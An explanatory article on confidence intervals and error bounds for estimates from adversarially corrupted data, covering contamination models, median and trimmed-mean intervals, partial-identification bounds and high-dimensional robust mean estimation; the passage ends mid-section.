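# Uncertainty quantification for models trained on adversarially corrupted data

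## Why does an ordinary confidence interval fail on corrupted data?

Uncertainty quantification attaches a margin of error to an estimate or a prediction. Nearly all of its standard tools assume that the data are a random sample of what the analyst wants to study. Data poisoning breaks that assumption because someone with an interest in the result inserts, alters or deletes some of the records a model learns from, for instance by publishing web pages that a crawler will collect or by casting votes in a public ranking. Robust statistics, the field that studies learning from such data, goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. Most research in the field is about getting a good estimate, and for a long time the question of how far to trust that estimate got much less attention.

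In the simplest case, an analyst draws n independent values from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and computes their average X̄. The usual 95% confidence interval is X̄ ± 1.96/√n. Its coverage, the probability over repeated draws of the sample that the interval contains θ, is 95%, and no shorter interval achieves this (Luo and Gao, 2024, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*). But the margin of 1.96/√n accounts only for random variation in which values are drawn.

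### One bad point in a hundred

Let n be 10,000, and let an adversary control 1% of the points, so the corrupted fraction ε is 0.01. The adversary places all 100 of those points 5 units above the true mean θ. This moves the average by the corrupted fraction times the displacement, or 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, as Bahng and Zhang (2026) show in *Robust Statistics*, a set of MIT lecture notes. The half-width of the interval is 1.96/100 = 0.0196, so a typical interval runs from about θ + 0.03 to θ + 0.07 and misses θ. The interval covers θ only if the average of the clean points falls more than three of its standard deviations below θ. That happens in about one in 900 samples, so the coverage is about 0.1% instead of the reported 95%.

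Collecting more data makes this worse. If the adversary keeps a 1% share, the shift stays at 0.05 while the interval shrinks around the wrong value:

| Sample size | Bad points | Shift of the average | Half-width | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.196 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.062 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.0196 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0062 | practically zero |

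The shift and the half-width are equal at roughly 1,540 points. Beyond that the interval misses more often than it hits.

Corrupted points can ruin the interval without being as conspicuous as a hundred points five standard deviations out, which any competent analyst would notice and delete. A hundred points scattered around 2.5 units above the mean shift the average by 0.025, which cuts coverage to about 29%. These points are hard to spot because a clean sample of this size has some 60 points more than 2.5 units above the mean anyway. Hiding bad points is even easier with many variables. In d dimensions, an ordinary clean point lies about √d from the centre, so, as Bahng and Zhang point out, the adversary can put every bad point at that distance in the same direction and move the average by ε√d. With 100 variables and 1% corruption, the shift is 0.1, and a filter that looks only at distance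 will not catch the bad points.

If nobody checks for outliers, a single corrupted point can move the average by any amount. One point placed 500 units away moves the average of 10,000 values by 0.05, and a point farther away moves it more. For this reason, the University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025) replaces the plain average with robust estimators such as the median, which limit the bias but don't remove it.

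### What the adversary may do

"One percent corrupted" can mean different things, and a proof that holds for one meaning may not hold for another. Five meanings matter most.

- In *Huber contamination*, each point comes from the clean distribution with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. The adversary chooses Q knowing the clean distribution and the analyst's method, but before any data exist. Bad points arrive independently of one another, and the adversary cannot pick out clean points to remove.
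- In a *total-variation ball*, the adversary swaps the clean distribution for any other within distance ε of it, where distance means the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The adversary knows what a Huber adversary knows and still acts blind to the sample, but can now thin out inconvenient clean data as well as add bad data. This version does not even need a villain: it equally describes an analyst whose assumed model is slightly wrong.
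- In *replacement contamination*, the adversary looks at the whole clean sample, knows the algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and then overwrites any εn points. Other names for it are "strong contamination" and "nasty noise". (Bahng and Zhang also call it Huber contamination, which clashes with the usual meaning.)
- With *label flips*, the adversary may change an ε fraction of the labels in a training set but none of the inputs. Blanc and Valiant (2025), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe a version in which the adversary commits to the flips in advance and another in which the adversary sees the sample first.
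- With a *fixed count*, the adversary gets k points, whatever the size of the data set. What the adversary knows varies from one study to another, though the usual worst case is full sight of the data.

The table's conclusion reverses if the number of bad points, k, stays fixed as n grows. Bad points at a distance D then shift the average by kD/n, which shrinks faster than the interval's 1/√n width, so more data helps as long as D is bounded. Poisoning experiments provide evidence on whether attacks on language models fit this description.

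At equal ε, the Huber adversary is the weakest of the three general adversaries and the replacement adversary is the strongest. A pairing argument relates the total-variation ball to the replacement adversary. For any distribution in the ball, we can pair each clean draw with a draw from that distribution so that the two differ with probability at most ε. A replacement adversary can then reproduce that distribution exactly by overwriting the clean draws that differ from their partners. For large n, there are almost never more than 2εn of these.

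How much the total-variation adversary's extra strength matters depends on the task. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) study the task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data. They prove that the sample size needed against a total-variation adversary at level ε lies, up to constant factors, between the sizes needed against a Huber adversary at ε and at 2ε. The difference is often mild, but they also show that for some pairs of distributions, a tiny relative increase in ε multiplies the required sample size by a power of itself, so doubling ε can require much more data.

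### Does it matter whether the adversary sees the data?

For some problems, it makes almost no difference whether the adversary sees the sample. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, note that estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution to within α takes on the order of d/α² points either way. In the two-distribution problem, Vallinayagam and colleagues find that seeing the sample helps the adversary no more than an arbitrarily small percentage increase in ε would.

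For some problems, however, an adversary who sees the sample is harder to defend against than a blind one. Canonne and colleagues consider a test of whether a mean is zero or at least α away from zero in some unknown direction. When the dimension is very large, the analyst needs about dε³/α⁴ points against a blind adversary and about dε²/α⁴ against one who sees the sample. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the second number is larger by a factor of 1/ε, which is 100 at 1% corruption. Keeping training data secret would therefore be a partial defence in theory. But they also give evidence that tests that run in a reasonable time need the larger sample even against a blind adversary, which would remove this advantage.

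Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) raised the general question in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. They proved that blind and sighted adversaries are equivalent when the adversary can only add points, or when the algorithm uses the data only through estimated averages. Blanc and Valiant then proved the equivalence for every algorithm and all the usual types of corruption. Their method is to collect a much larger sample and run the algorithm on a random part of it. The adversary cannot know which points the algorithm will use, and any coordinated plan has nearly the same effect as a random choice among blind plans.

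The "much larger" sample in the theorem grows as the fourth power of the small one, so a method that runs on 10,000 points would need something like 10¹⁶, before constants. Some increase is unavoidable, since the mean-testing problem has settings where n points suffice against a blind adversary and about n^(4/3) are necessary against a sighted one. The theorem therefore settles what is learnable in principle, but it does not justify assuming that the attacker was blind when the data set is fixed.

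It can also matter who picks the positions of the bad points. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the data with one who chooses the subset. The two are essentially equivalent if a learning method has to work for every distribution of inputs. But if the input distribution is fixed and the method has to run in reasonable time, the ratio between the corruption rates it can tolerate under the two adversaries can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Their construction hides a secret key in the labels. An adversary limited to random positions can only add a record that contradicts a genuine one, so the learner can tell that this bit of the key is unreliable. If the adversary can choose the positions, it can flip the bit without the learner being able to detect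 the change. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it shows that the choice of corruption model is not always a technicality.

An analyst is safer relying on a guarantee proved against replacement contamination, because it also covers the weaker adversaries, with a small allowance for the random number of bad points. A guarantee proved only for Huber contamination may not cover someone who edited the file after reading it.

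### Why the bootstrap, ensembles and posteriors do not help

The bootstrap fails almost as badly as the interval X̄ ± 1.96/√n, even though it does not use the normal formula. It redraws n points with replacement from the data, recomputes the estimate, repeats this many times, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. In the 1% example, each redrawn sample has about 100 bad points, give or take 10, so practically every recomputed average is about 0.05 too high. The bad points also inflate the measured variance from 1 to about 1.24, which increases the half-width from 0.0196 to 0.0218, but coverage rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. More generally, Luo and Gao point out that the usual justification for the bootstrap relies on large-sample theory, which does not apply to Huber contamination without further assumptions about the bad data.

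Ensembles can fail in the same way. The analyst trains several models, with different random seeds or on different resamples, and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. If the corruption shifts all the models in the same direction, their predictions will agree and the error bar will be too small. On clean data, the analyst can instead train several models on disjoint pieces of the data and use another piece to pick a good one. Blanc and colleagues prove that this method can fail when the adversary has seen the whole data set, because corruptions coordinated across the pieces destroy the independence it relies on. They also find a subtler procedure that works, so splitting can still help, but the standard argument for it no longer holds.

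Bayesian inference combines a prior distribution for θ with the likelihood of the data to produce a posterior distribution. With a flat prior, the 95% posterior interval in the example is again X̄ ± 1.96/√n, with the same 0.1% coverage. Besides shifting a posterior, an attacker can steer it toward a chosen target. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows how to do this by only deleting or duplicating genuine records. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) covers the same kind of attack on selected quantities or on the decision that depends on them.

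One attack on Bayesian inference gives each record i a whole-number weight wᵢ, where 0 deletes the record, 1 keeps it and 2 duplicates it. The sum of |wᵢ − 1| may not exceed a budget. The rate at which a posterior average changes with wᵢ equals the posterior covariance between the averaged quantity and the log-likelihood of record i. An attacker who can draw samples from the posterior can therefore estimate which records move the average furthest from the attacker's target, and delete them. In experiments, deleting a handful of observations was enough to change a decision. This is a worst case, because the attacker knows the data, the prior, the likelihood and the decision-maker's utilities.

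All these methods fail because they measure how much the result would vary from one random sample to another. Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, treat that variation as the weakest adversary on their list, one who replaces randomly chosen points with fresh clean draws. In the running example, replacing 100 of the 10,000 points this way typically moves the average by about 0.0014. The adversary who chose the values moved it by 0.05, about 35 times as far. The analyst cannot estimate that bias and subtract it, because ε cannot be determined from the data alone.

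### What the guarantee is about

An analyst may want to predict the next clean observation rather than estimate θ, a fixed property of the clean population. The attack that ruined the confidence interval for θ barely affects a prediction interval. A 95% prediction interval has to allow for the spread of single values, so its half-width is about 1.96 instead of 0.0196. Shifting it by 0.05 lowers its coverage only from 95% to 94.97%.

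That comfort holds on average over new cases, but an attacker may care about only one. Someone who wants a spam filter to pass a particular message, or a classifier to misread a particular face, can succeed without visibly changing overall accuracy. The relevant guarantee is then that the model's output on that input would have been the same even if up to k training records had been different. This guarantee compares the poisoned model with the clean one, so it still holds if both misread the face in the same way.

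Even for a single number, an estimate from corrupted data can be much closer to the clean-data estimate than to the truth. Iverson and colleagues work this out for the median of normal data with one bad point. The usual accuracy bounds imply only that the bad point moves the median by at most order 1/√n, because both the clean and corrupted medians are that close to the true value θ. The actual movement is of order 1/n. With 10,000 points, and ignoring constants, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

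## How wide must an interval be when the corrupted fraction is known?

An analyst who knows ε can correct the interval by replacing the average with an estimator that the adversary can shift only by a limited amount, then adding that amount to the margin of error. For the mean of a normal distribution, the median works as this estimator.

### The median interval

The median is the middle value of the sorted sample, so a bad point's effect on it depends only on which side of the middle the point falls. A point 500 units above θ pulls the median no further than a point 5 units above it. In the running example, 100 of the 10,000 points are bad, and they do the most damage when they are all on one side. If they are all above the middle, the median is where about 50.5% of the clean distribution lies below it, which is 0.0127 above θ, compared with a shift of 0.05 for the average.

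This protection weakens as ε grows. With unlimited data, the median's worst shift is 0.32 at 20% corruption, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%, and it becomes infinite at 50%, the median's breakdown point. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), no estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor for any ε below one half.

An interval around the median still needs a wider margin to account for corruption. *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* (2004) warns against "naive" intervals that omit this widening. In the running example, the textbook 95% margin for a median is about 2.46/√n. If the corrupted 1% of points all lie on one side, the interval with that margin covers θ about 82% of the time at n = 10,000 and about 11% of the time at n = 100,000.

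Luo and Gao give a 95% interval that accounts for the bias:

sample median ± √(2.1π) × (1.36/√n + ε)

The constants come from a short argument:

1. With probability 95%, the share of clean sample values below any given point differs from the true probability by at most 1.36/√n, at all points simultaneously. (This is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.)
2. Overwriting εn values changes any such share by at most ε.
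3. Half of the observed values lie below the sample median, so the true probability of falling below it is within 1.36/√n + ε of one half.
4. The normal density at its centre is 1/√(2π), so an error in probability becomes an error in distance when multiplied by about √(2π). Writing 2.1 instead of 2 allows for the density falling off away from the centre, and is enough as long as 1.36/√n + ε stays below about 0.15.

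Luo and Gao state the result for Huber contamination, but these steps don't assume that the adversary acts without seeing the clean data, so the interval is also valid under replacement contamination.

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the half-width is 2.57 × (0.0136 + 0.01), or about 0.061. The clean interval's half-width was 0.0196, so protecting against 1% corruption makes the interval about three times as wide. A direct calculation for this case shows that smaller half-widths suffice, about 0.033 against a Huber adversary and 0.050 against a replacement adversary, who can see the direction of the sample's error and increase it.

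The half-width has a sampling part, which shrinks as data accumulate, and a contamination part, which doesn't:

| Sample size | Clean half-width | Sampling part | Contamination part (ε = 0.01) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.026 | 0.136 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

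The two parts are equal at about 18,500 points. Beyond that, reducing ε helps more than collecting more data of the same quality. The guarantee also holds only for an interval computed once from a fixed sample. An analyst who recomputes the interval as records arrive needs a stronger guarantee.

### Why the contamination part never goes away

No estimator can remove the contamination part, because two different clean distributions can produce identical corrupted data. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) derive a general lower bound from this fact in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*. The construction is simple for two normal distributions.

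Let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of normal distributions with variance 1 and means θ₁ and θ₂, and let t be the total-variation distance between them. The curve max(p₁, p₂), which takes the larger density at each point, has area 1 + t under it. If t = ε/(1 − ε), multiplying this curve by 1 − ε makes the area 1, so the result is the density of a probability distribution, M.

M contains a copy of (1 − ε)p₁, and the remainder has mass ε. If the clean data have mean θ₁, an adversary can rescale this remainder and use it as the contaminating distribution Q, so that the analyst sees data from M. M also contains a copy of (1 − ε)p₂, so an adversary can produce M when the mean is θ₂ too. The analyst therefore can't tell which mean is the true one, however much data from M they collect.

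For ε = 0.01, the two means are 0.0253 apart, or about 2.5ε. A valid 95% interval may miss θ₁ in at most 5% of samples from M, and θ₂ in at most 5%. It must therefore contain both in at least 90% of samples, so its half-width must be at least 0.0127 in those samples. This is also the most a Huber adversary can shift the median, so with unlimited data no method can guarantee a smaller error than the median does. Against a total-variation adversary, the same reasoning gives a minimum half-width of 0.0251, close to the 0.026 in the table.

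In the worst case, unlimited data with 1% Huber contamination lets us estimate θ no more precisely than about 24,000 clean points would.

Combining this with the ordinary sampling error, Chen and colleagues prove that the minimax rate is the larger of 1/√n and ε, up to constants. An adversary who corrupts fewer than about √n points therefore doesn't change the order of the error. They also prove the corresponding result in many dimensions, where the sampling error grows with the number of variables and computation becomes a separate difficulty.

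### The Horowitz–Manski bounds

The results so far assume that the clean data are normal, or at least symmetric, because otherwise the median and the mean can differ. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), by the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski, works out what can be learned from the data without any such assumption. It is the working paper behind their *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995).

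An analyst who knows an upper limit λ on the probability that a record is wrong can bound the clean median by taking the observed distribution as given and considering every clean distribution that could have produced it. Under "contaminated sampling", where errors occur independently of the true values (as in Huber contamination), the clean median must lie between the observed quantiles at levels (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2. Under "corrupted sampling", where errors may depend on the true values, the levels are 1/2 − λ and 1/2 + λ. With λ = 0.01, the bounds are the 49.5% and 50.5% quantiles in the first case and the 49% and 51% quantiles in the second.

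The mean also has bounds under contaminated sampling. The lowest possible clean mean is the average after discarding the highest λ fraction of the data, and the highest possible is the average after discarding the lowest λ fraction. If 1% of a very large sample sits 5 units above θ, these bounds run from θ to about θ + 0.077. The true mean equals the lower bound because the corrupted points are exactly the top 1%. An analyst who knows that the clean distribution is symmetric can use the bounds on the median instead, which run only from θ to θ + 0.025.

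*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this literature, notes that the mean has finite bounds even though a single bad point can move the average anywhere. Before seeing the data, the analyst can't guarantee any finite width, since the adversary may place points arbitrarily far out. After seeing the data, the analyst knows how far out the points are, so the bounds are finite but widen with that distance. Under corrupted sampling, seeing the data isn't enough, because the adversary may have deleted genuine extreme values. The mean then has finite bounds only if the analyst knows the range of possible values.

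Horowitz and Manski applied the bounds to 1989 US household incomes. Up to 12.1% of the households had given incomplete answers or none, and the Census Bureau had filled the gaps with imputed values. No adversary was involved. If failure to answer had nothing to do with income, the median income lay between $25,482 and $33,026. Without that assumption, it lay between $21,954 and $37,273.

They conclude that reporting such bounds makes more sense than reporting a single robust estimate, because the data don't determine a single value. This seems right for anyone who has to act on the result, although the analyst has to commit to a λ. However, they didn't develop confidence intervals for the bounds. In a finite sample the end points have sampling error, so an interval for the true value has to extend beyond them.

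### Means of heavy-tailed data

For skewed data such as incomes or losses, where the analyst wants the mean and the median is no substitute, the usual tool is the trimmed mean. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, analyse this version for replacement contamination and coverage 1 − α:

1. Compute k as εn rounded down, plus log(4/α) rounded up.
2. Sort the data and discard the k smallest and the k largest values.
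3. Average the rest.

With 10,000 points, 1% corruption and 95% coverage, k is 100 + 5 = 105, so the estimate is the average of the middle 9,790 values. A winsorized mean differs only in the second step, where the analyst replaces the extreme values with the cut-off values instead of discarding them.

If the clean distribution has a finite variance σ², the error of the trimmed mean is, with probability 1 − α, at most a constant times

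σ√ε + σ√(log(4/α)/n)

Again, only part of the width shrinks as n grows. The rest is now of order √ε instead of ε. At 1% corruption, that is 0.1σ instead of 0.01σ, ignoring constant factors.

The increase is unavoidable. Suppose that 99% of the observed values are 0 and 1% are 10σ. The clean values may all be 0, with the adversary having added the rest, so that the true mean is 0. Or the large values may be genuine, with the adversary's points imitating the clean distribution, so that the true mean is 0.1σ. Both clean distributions have variance at most σ², and the observed data are the same in both cases. For general ε, the rare value is σ/√ε and the two means differ by ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε. This ambiguity doesn't arise if the clean data are known to be normal, because a normal distribution almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from the mean, so the analyst knows that such points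 are fake.

Between these cases, the required width depends on how heavy the tails are. Oliveira and colleagues show that if the clean data have a finite p-th moment, meaning that the average of |X − μ|ᵖ is finite, the unavoidable term is of order ε^(1−1/p). At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and scale, this term is about 0.03 for p = 4, 0.1 for p = 2 and 0.2 for p = 1.5, where the variance may be infinite.

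The trimmed mean has an error of the optimal order under each of these moment conditions, but not for every narrower class of distributions, as *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) points out. With normal data, for example, when all the bad points are at the top, cutting 1% from each end removes them along with the lowest genuine values. The resulting estimate is about 0.027 too high, compared with 0.0127 for the median.

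These error bounds are hard to turn into usable intervals because their constants are large. In *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) proved one of the first optimal bounds of this kind. Their method uses half of the sample to choose the cut-offs and averages the other half, and it pulls in more than 8εn values at each end, where n is the full sample size. In *Winsorized mean estimation with heavy tails and adversarial contamination*, Kock and Preinerstorfer (2025) avoid the split and pull in only slightly more than εn values at each end when n is large. Their method allows any ε below one half, while the earlier one needs ε below 1/16. They also correct an example that Lugosi and Mendelson had used to show that σ√ε is necessary.

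Even so, the constant multiplying σ√ε in Kock and Preinerstorfer's main theorem is at least about 18. At 1% corruption, the contamination part alone is then about 1.8σ, whereas the example with zeros and 10σ requires a half-width of only 0.05σ. They say their constants are probably too pessimistic, and they give a more complicated bound with smaller ones. The analyst also needs a trustworthy upper limit on σ, which can't come from the variance of the corrupted sample. For heavy-tailed data, then, the theory shows how the width must scale with ε, but it doesn't yet provide a margin as practical as the one for the median.

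Lugosi and Mendelson note that their method needs only an upper limit on ε, but the guaranteed error is then based on that limit, even if the data are cleaner. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) similarly treats unknown ε as a different kind of problem from known ε, where an error bound converts directly into a confidence set.

### Collecting every plausible clean distribution

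Instead of putting a margin around an estimate, the analyst can test each candidate value of θ and keep those that could have produced the data. This approach comes from distributionally robust optimization, a field that looks for decisions that hold up under every distribution in some plausible set. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, keep a candidate θ if some distribution Q passes two checks:

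- Q is within total-variation distance ε of the clean distribution for θ, so the adversary could have produced it.
- The observed data are within Kullback–Leibler divergence r of Q, so random sampling from Q could have produced them. (The chance that n draws from Q look like a given data set is roughly e^(−nr) when the divergence between the two is r.)

They prove that every other valid rule must include all of these candidates, whatever the data. If a rule left one out, an adversary could choose the matching Q, and data like those observed would then occur with probability at least about e^(−nr). The rule would miss the true θ that often, which breaks its guarantee.

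This result covers only rules whose output changes continuously with the data, and "valid" means that the probability of missing θ falls faster than e^(−nr), which for a fixed r is much stricter than 95% coverage. For continuous data the set is slightly too small to be valid, so the analyst has to enlarge it by an arbitrarily small amount. The set can also be hard to compute, and it need not be an interval. In one example, with normal data, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.43, it consists of two pieces, from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2. The best interval of fixed width runs from −2 to 2. That interval is centred on Huber's estimator, a kind of average that caps the influence of distant points.

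Chan and colleagues prove that the median gives the smallest fixed margin that works in the worst case, if the probability of missing θ need only tend to zero at no particular rate. But the set can still be much smaller when the attack is not the worst case. Suppose again that 1% of the values sit exactly 5 units above θ. With unlimited data, the set shrinks to the single point θ, because those values use the adversary's whole budget and no other normal distribution is within 0.01 of the observed one. The margin around the median stays at 0.025. This gain requires the clean data to be exactly normal and ε to be exactly right. If the analyst doesn't assume a known shape, the set includes distributions with a little mass arbitrarily far away, so it no longer bounds the mean.

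## How are error bounds obtained for models with many parameters?

In a model with many parameters, an adversary can cause a small error in each one, and these errors add up. Suppose that each record consists of d = 10,000 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and its own unknown mean. Then θ is the list of these means, and the error of an estimate is its straight-line distance from θ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the individual means.

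With d = 10,000 variables, a clean record lies about √d = 100 from θ, give or take one or two. The attack described earlier, which puts every bad record at this typical distance in the same direction, therefore moves the average ten times as far as it did with 100 variables. If an adversary sets 1% of the records to θ plus 1 in each coordinate, the average moves by ε√d = 0.01 × 100 = 1. The average of a million clean records would have an error of only about √(d/n) = 0.1.

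Taking the median of each coordinate slightly increases the error. Each median moves by 0.0127, as in one dimension, but all 10,000 move, so the total error is 0.0127 × √10,000 = 1.27. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the records, is about 1 away from θ. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives worst-case errors of order ε√d for both.

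An analyst who needs only one number, chosen in advance, can avoid the problem. For example, the sum of a record's 10,000 coordinates, divided by 100, has variance 1 in clean data. The median of these scaled sums is off by 0.0127, and the interval from the one-dimensional case applies for any d. Taking the median of each coordinate first and then combining the 10,000 medians gives an error 100 times as large. It is harder to find a single estimate that is accurate in every direction.

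### The Tukey median

John Tukey proposed such an estimate in 1975. The depth of a candidate point is the smallest share of records that a flat boundary through it can leave on one side. The Tukey median is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median.

For normal data under Huber contamination with ε below 1/5, Chen and colleagues prove that the Tukey median's error is at most a constant times (√(d/n) + ε), and that no estimator achieves a better order. About √(dn) records can be bad before the order of the error changes, compared with about √n for the coordinate medians. With n = 1,000,000 records in d = 10,000 dimensions, that is 100,000 bad records compared with 1,000. If the analyst knows ε, a ball of radius C(√(d/n) + ε) around the Tukey median is a valid confidence set of optimal order, as *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* points out, although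 the constant C is unspecified.

The depth of a point depends on the worst of infinitely many directions, and computing it is NP-hard in general. The number of steps needed to check a fine enough grid of directions grows like 2^d, which has more than 3,000 digits when d = 10,000. Sampling directions at random doesn't help either, because corrupted data look normal in almost all of them. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) compares the search to looking for a needle in an exponentially large haystack.

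### The filter algorithm

In 2016, two research groups found fast methods whose error depends little or not at all on d. They rely on the fact that the analyst doesn't have to find every bad record. Bad records scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from clean ones, but their pulls mostly cancel. Only records that pull together do damage, and they increase the variance in the direction of the pull. The filter algorithm uses this as follows:

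1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the current records.
2. Find the direction in which the records vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the top eigenvalue.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would give, stop and report the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the average along that direction, remove records that are far out, and return to step 1.

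In the example, the variance along the direction of the attack is about 100 instead of 1. Along that direction, the bad records lie 99 units from the average and almost all clean records lie within 6 units of it, so one round removes all the bad records.

The removal rule matters when a cleverer adversary places the bad records among the clean ones. For normally distributed data, the algorithm looks for a cut-off beyond which there are clearly more records than a normal distribution would produce, and removes everything beyond it. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that at least two-thirds of the removed records are bad.

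If the analyst assumes only that the clean covariance is bounded, the algorithm instead removes each of the εn farthest records with a probability proportional to its squared distance along the direction. On average, this removes at least as many bad records as clean ones. Every round removes at least one record, so the process ends. In experiments on real data, it usually took only a few rounds.

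A randomized filter can fail by chance, and the simplest analysis guarantees success only with probability 2/3, which is too low for a 95% confidence set. If the filter removes records independently of one another, its probability of failure falls exponentially as εn grows. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, show that the filter's error is close to order √ε + √(d/n) under bounded covariance, and that raising the confidence level increases the error bound about as little as it does with clean normal data.

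### From variance to an error bound

Suppose the bad records, an ε fraction of the data, move the average by δ in some direction. They must then lie an average of δ/ε from θ in that direction. Their average squared distance is at least (δ/ε)², because a mean of squares is never less than the square of the mean. They therefore add at least about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance.

With 1% corruption, shifting the mean by 1 adds 100 to a variance that should be 1. A shift of 0.1 adds 1, and a shift of 0.02 adds only 0.04. An adversary therefore cannot hide a large shift but can easily hide a small one.

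The same argument bounds the error. If the largest variance in any direction is 1 + λ, the bad records can't have moved the average by much more than √(ελ). The analyst can compute λ from the corrupted data.

A rigorous bound also has to cover the clean records that a replacement adversary deleted. Let a be the distance between the average of the bad records and the average of the surviving clean ones. Along the line joining the two averages, the variance of all the data is

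(1 − ε) × (variance of the clean records) + ε × (variance of the bad records) + ε(1 − ε)a²

This can't exceed 1 + λ, which limits a, and the overall average lies εa from the clean one. For normal data with 1% corruption and unlimited records, deleting extreme values can lower the first term to no less than 0.915 and move the clean average by no more than 0.027. The error is therefore at most

0.027 + √(0.01 × (λ + 0.085)/0.99)

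Before filtering, the example has λ = 99, which gives a bound of 1.03 when the actual error is 1. If the top eigenvalue were 1.1, the bound would be 0.07, and if it were exactly 1, the bound would be 0.056. The filter may also remove some clean records, so the allowance for missing records has to be larger after filtering.

This calculation assumes that the analyst knows both ε and the variance of the clean data. If ε is unknown, a valid confidence set has to be much larger. If the analyst knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, it might be close to zero in some direction, and bad records could then raise the observed variance to 1 without being detected. In that case, the bound for λ = 0 rises to order √ε, or about 0.1 at 1% corruption.

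### How small the error can get

Diakonikolas and Kane's survey gives these orders of error against replacement contamination, with enough data to make the sampling error negligible:

| Clean data | Best possible error | Error of fast methods | Fast methods at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
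| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | √ε | 0.1 |

None of these errors grows with d, but the amount of data required does. The guarantee for light-tailed data requires on the order of d/ε² records, and the one for bounded covariance requires about d/ε. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million and 1 million records, respectively.

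The fast methods fall short of the best possible order of error only for normal data. The filter examines one direction at a time, and a record looks suspicious only if it lies on the order of √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the mean in that direction. An adversary can put all the bad records just inside that limit and move the average by about ε√log(1/ε).

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give evidence that no fast method can avoid this. They consider statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions of a record and include most known techniques, such as the filter. Their adversary produces data that are normal in every direction except one, and along that hidden direction the first m moments (the averages of x, x², and so on up to the m-th power)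 still match those of a normal distribution. An algorithm has to examine moments of order m + 1 to detect the difference, and there are about d^(m+1) of these. For m = 3 and d = 10,000, that is 10¹⁶.

As ε shrinks, the adversary can match more moments, so the computation needed for an error of order ε grows faster than any fixed power of d. The proof assumes an adversary limited to a total-variation ball, but the bound also applies to a replacement adversary, who can imitate that one. The proof doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of some other kind. A slower algorithm does reach order ε, in time that roughly matches the lower bound.

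This obstacle does not arise if the adversary can only add records. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues give a fast algorithm for this case that examines many directions at once, using the fact that a clean record is rarely far from the centre in several perpendicular directions. Its error is about 1.8ε for small ε, or 0.018 at 1% corruption, compared with an unavoidable error of 0.0127. Bahng and Zhang state that a fast algorithm can also achieve error of order ε when the adversary replaces records, but this conflicts with the statistical query evidence. It seems safer to rely on an error of order ε only when the adversary cannot delete records.

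In practice the loss is small, since √log(1/ε) is 2.1 at 1% corruption and 3.0 at 0.01%. Not knowing the covariance causes a much larger loss. Even then, light tails allow an error well below √ε in theory, but Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, give evidence that fast methods may not be able to reach it. They show that several natural ways of improving on current fast methods would also solve small-set expansion, a graph problem that Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer conjectured to be hard.

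### How far an attack moves the estimate

An analyst may also want to know how different the estimate would have been without the attack. Iverson and colleagues define the empirical sensitivity of an estimator as the largest distance its output can move when an adversary sees a clean sample and rewrites up to an ε fraction of it. They prove that for normal data, any estimator whose clean-data error has the optimal order √(d/n) must have a sensitivity of at least order

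ε + √(εd/n)

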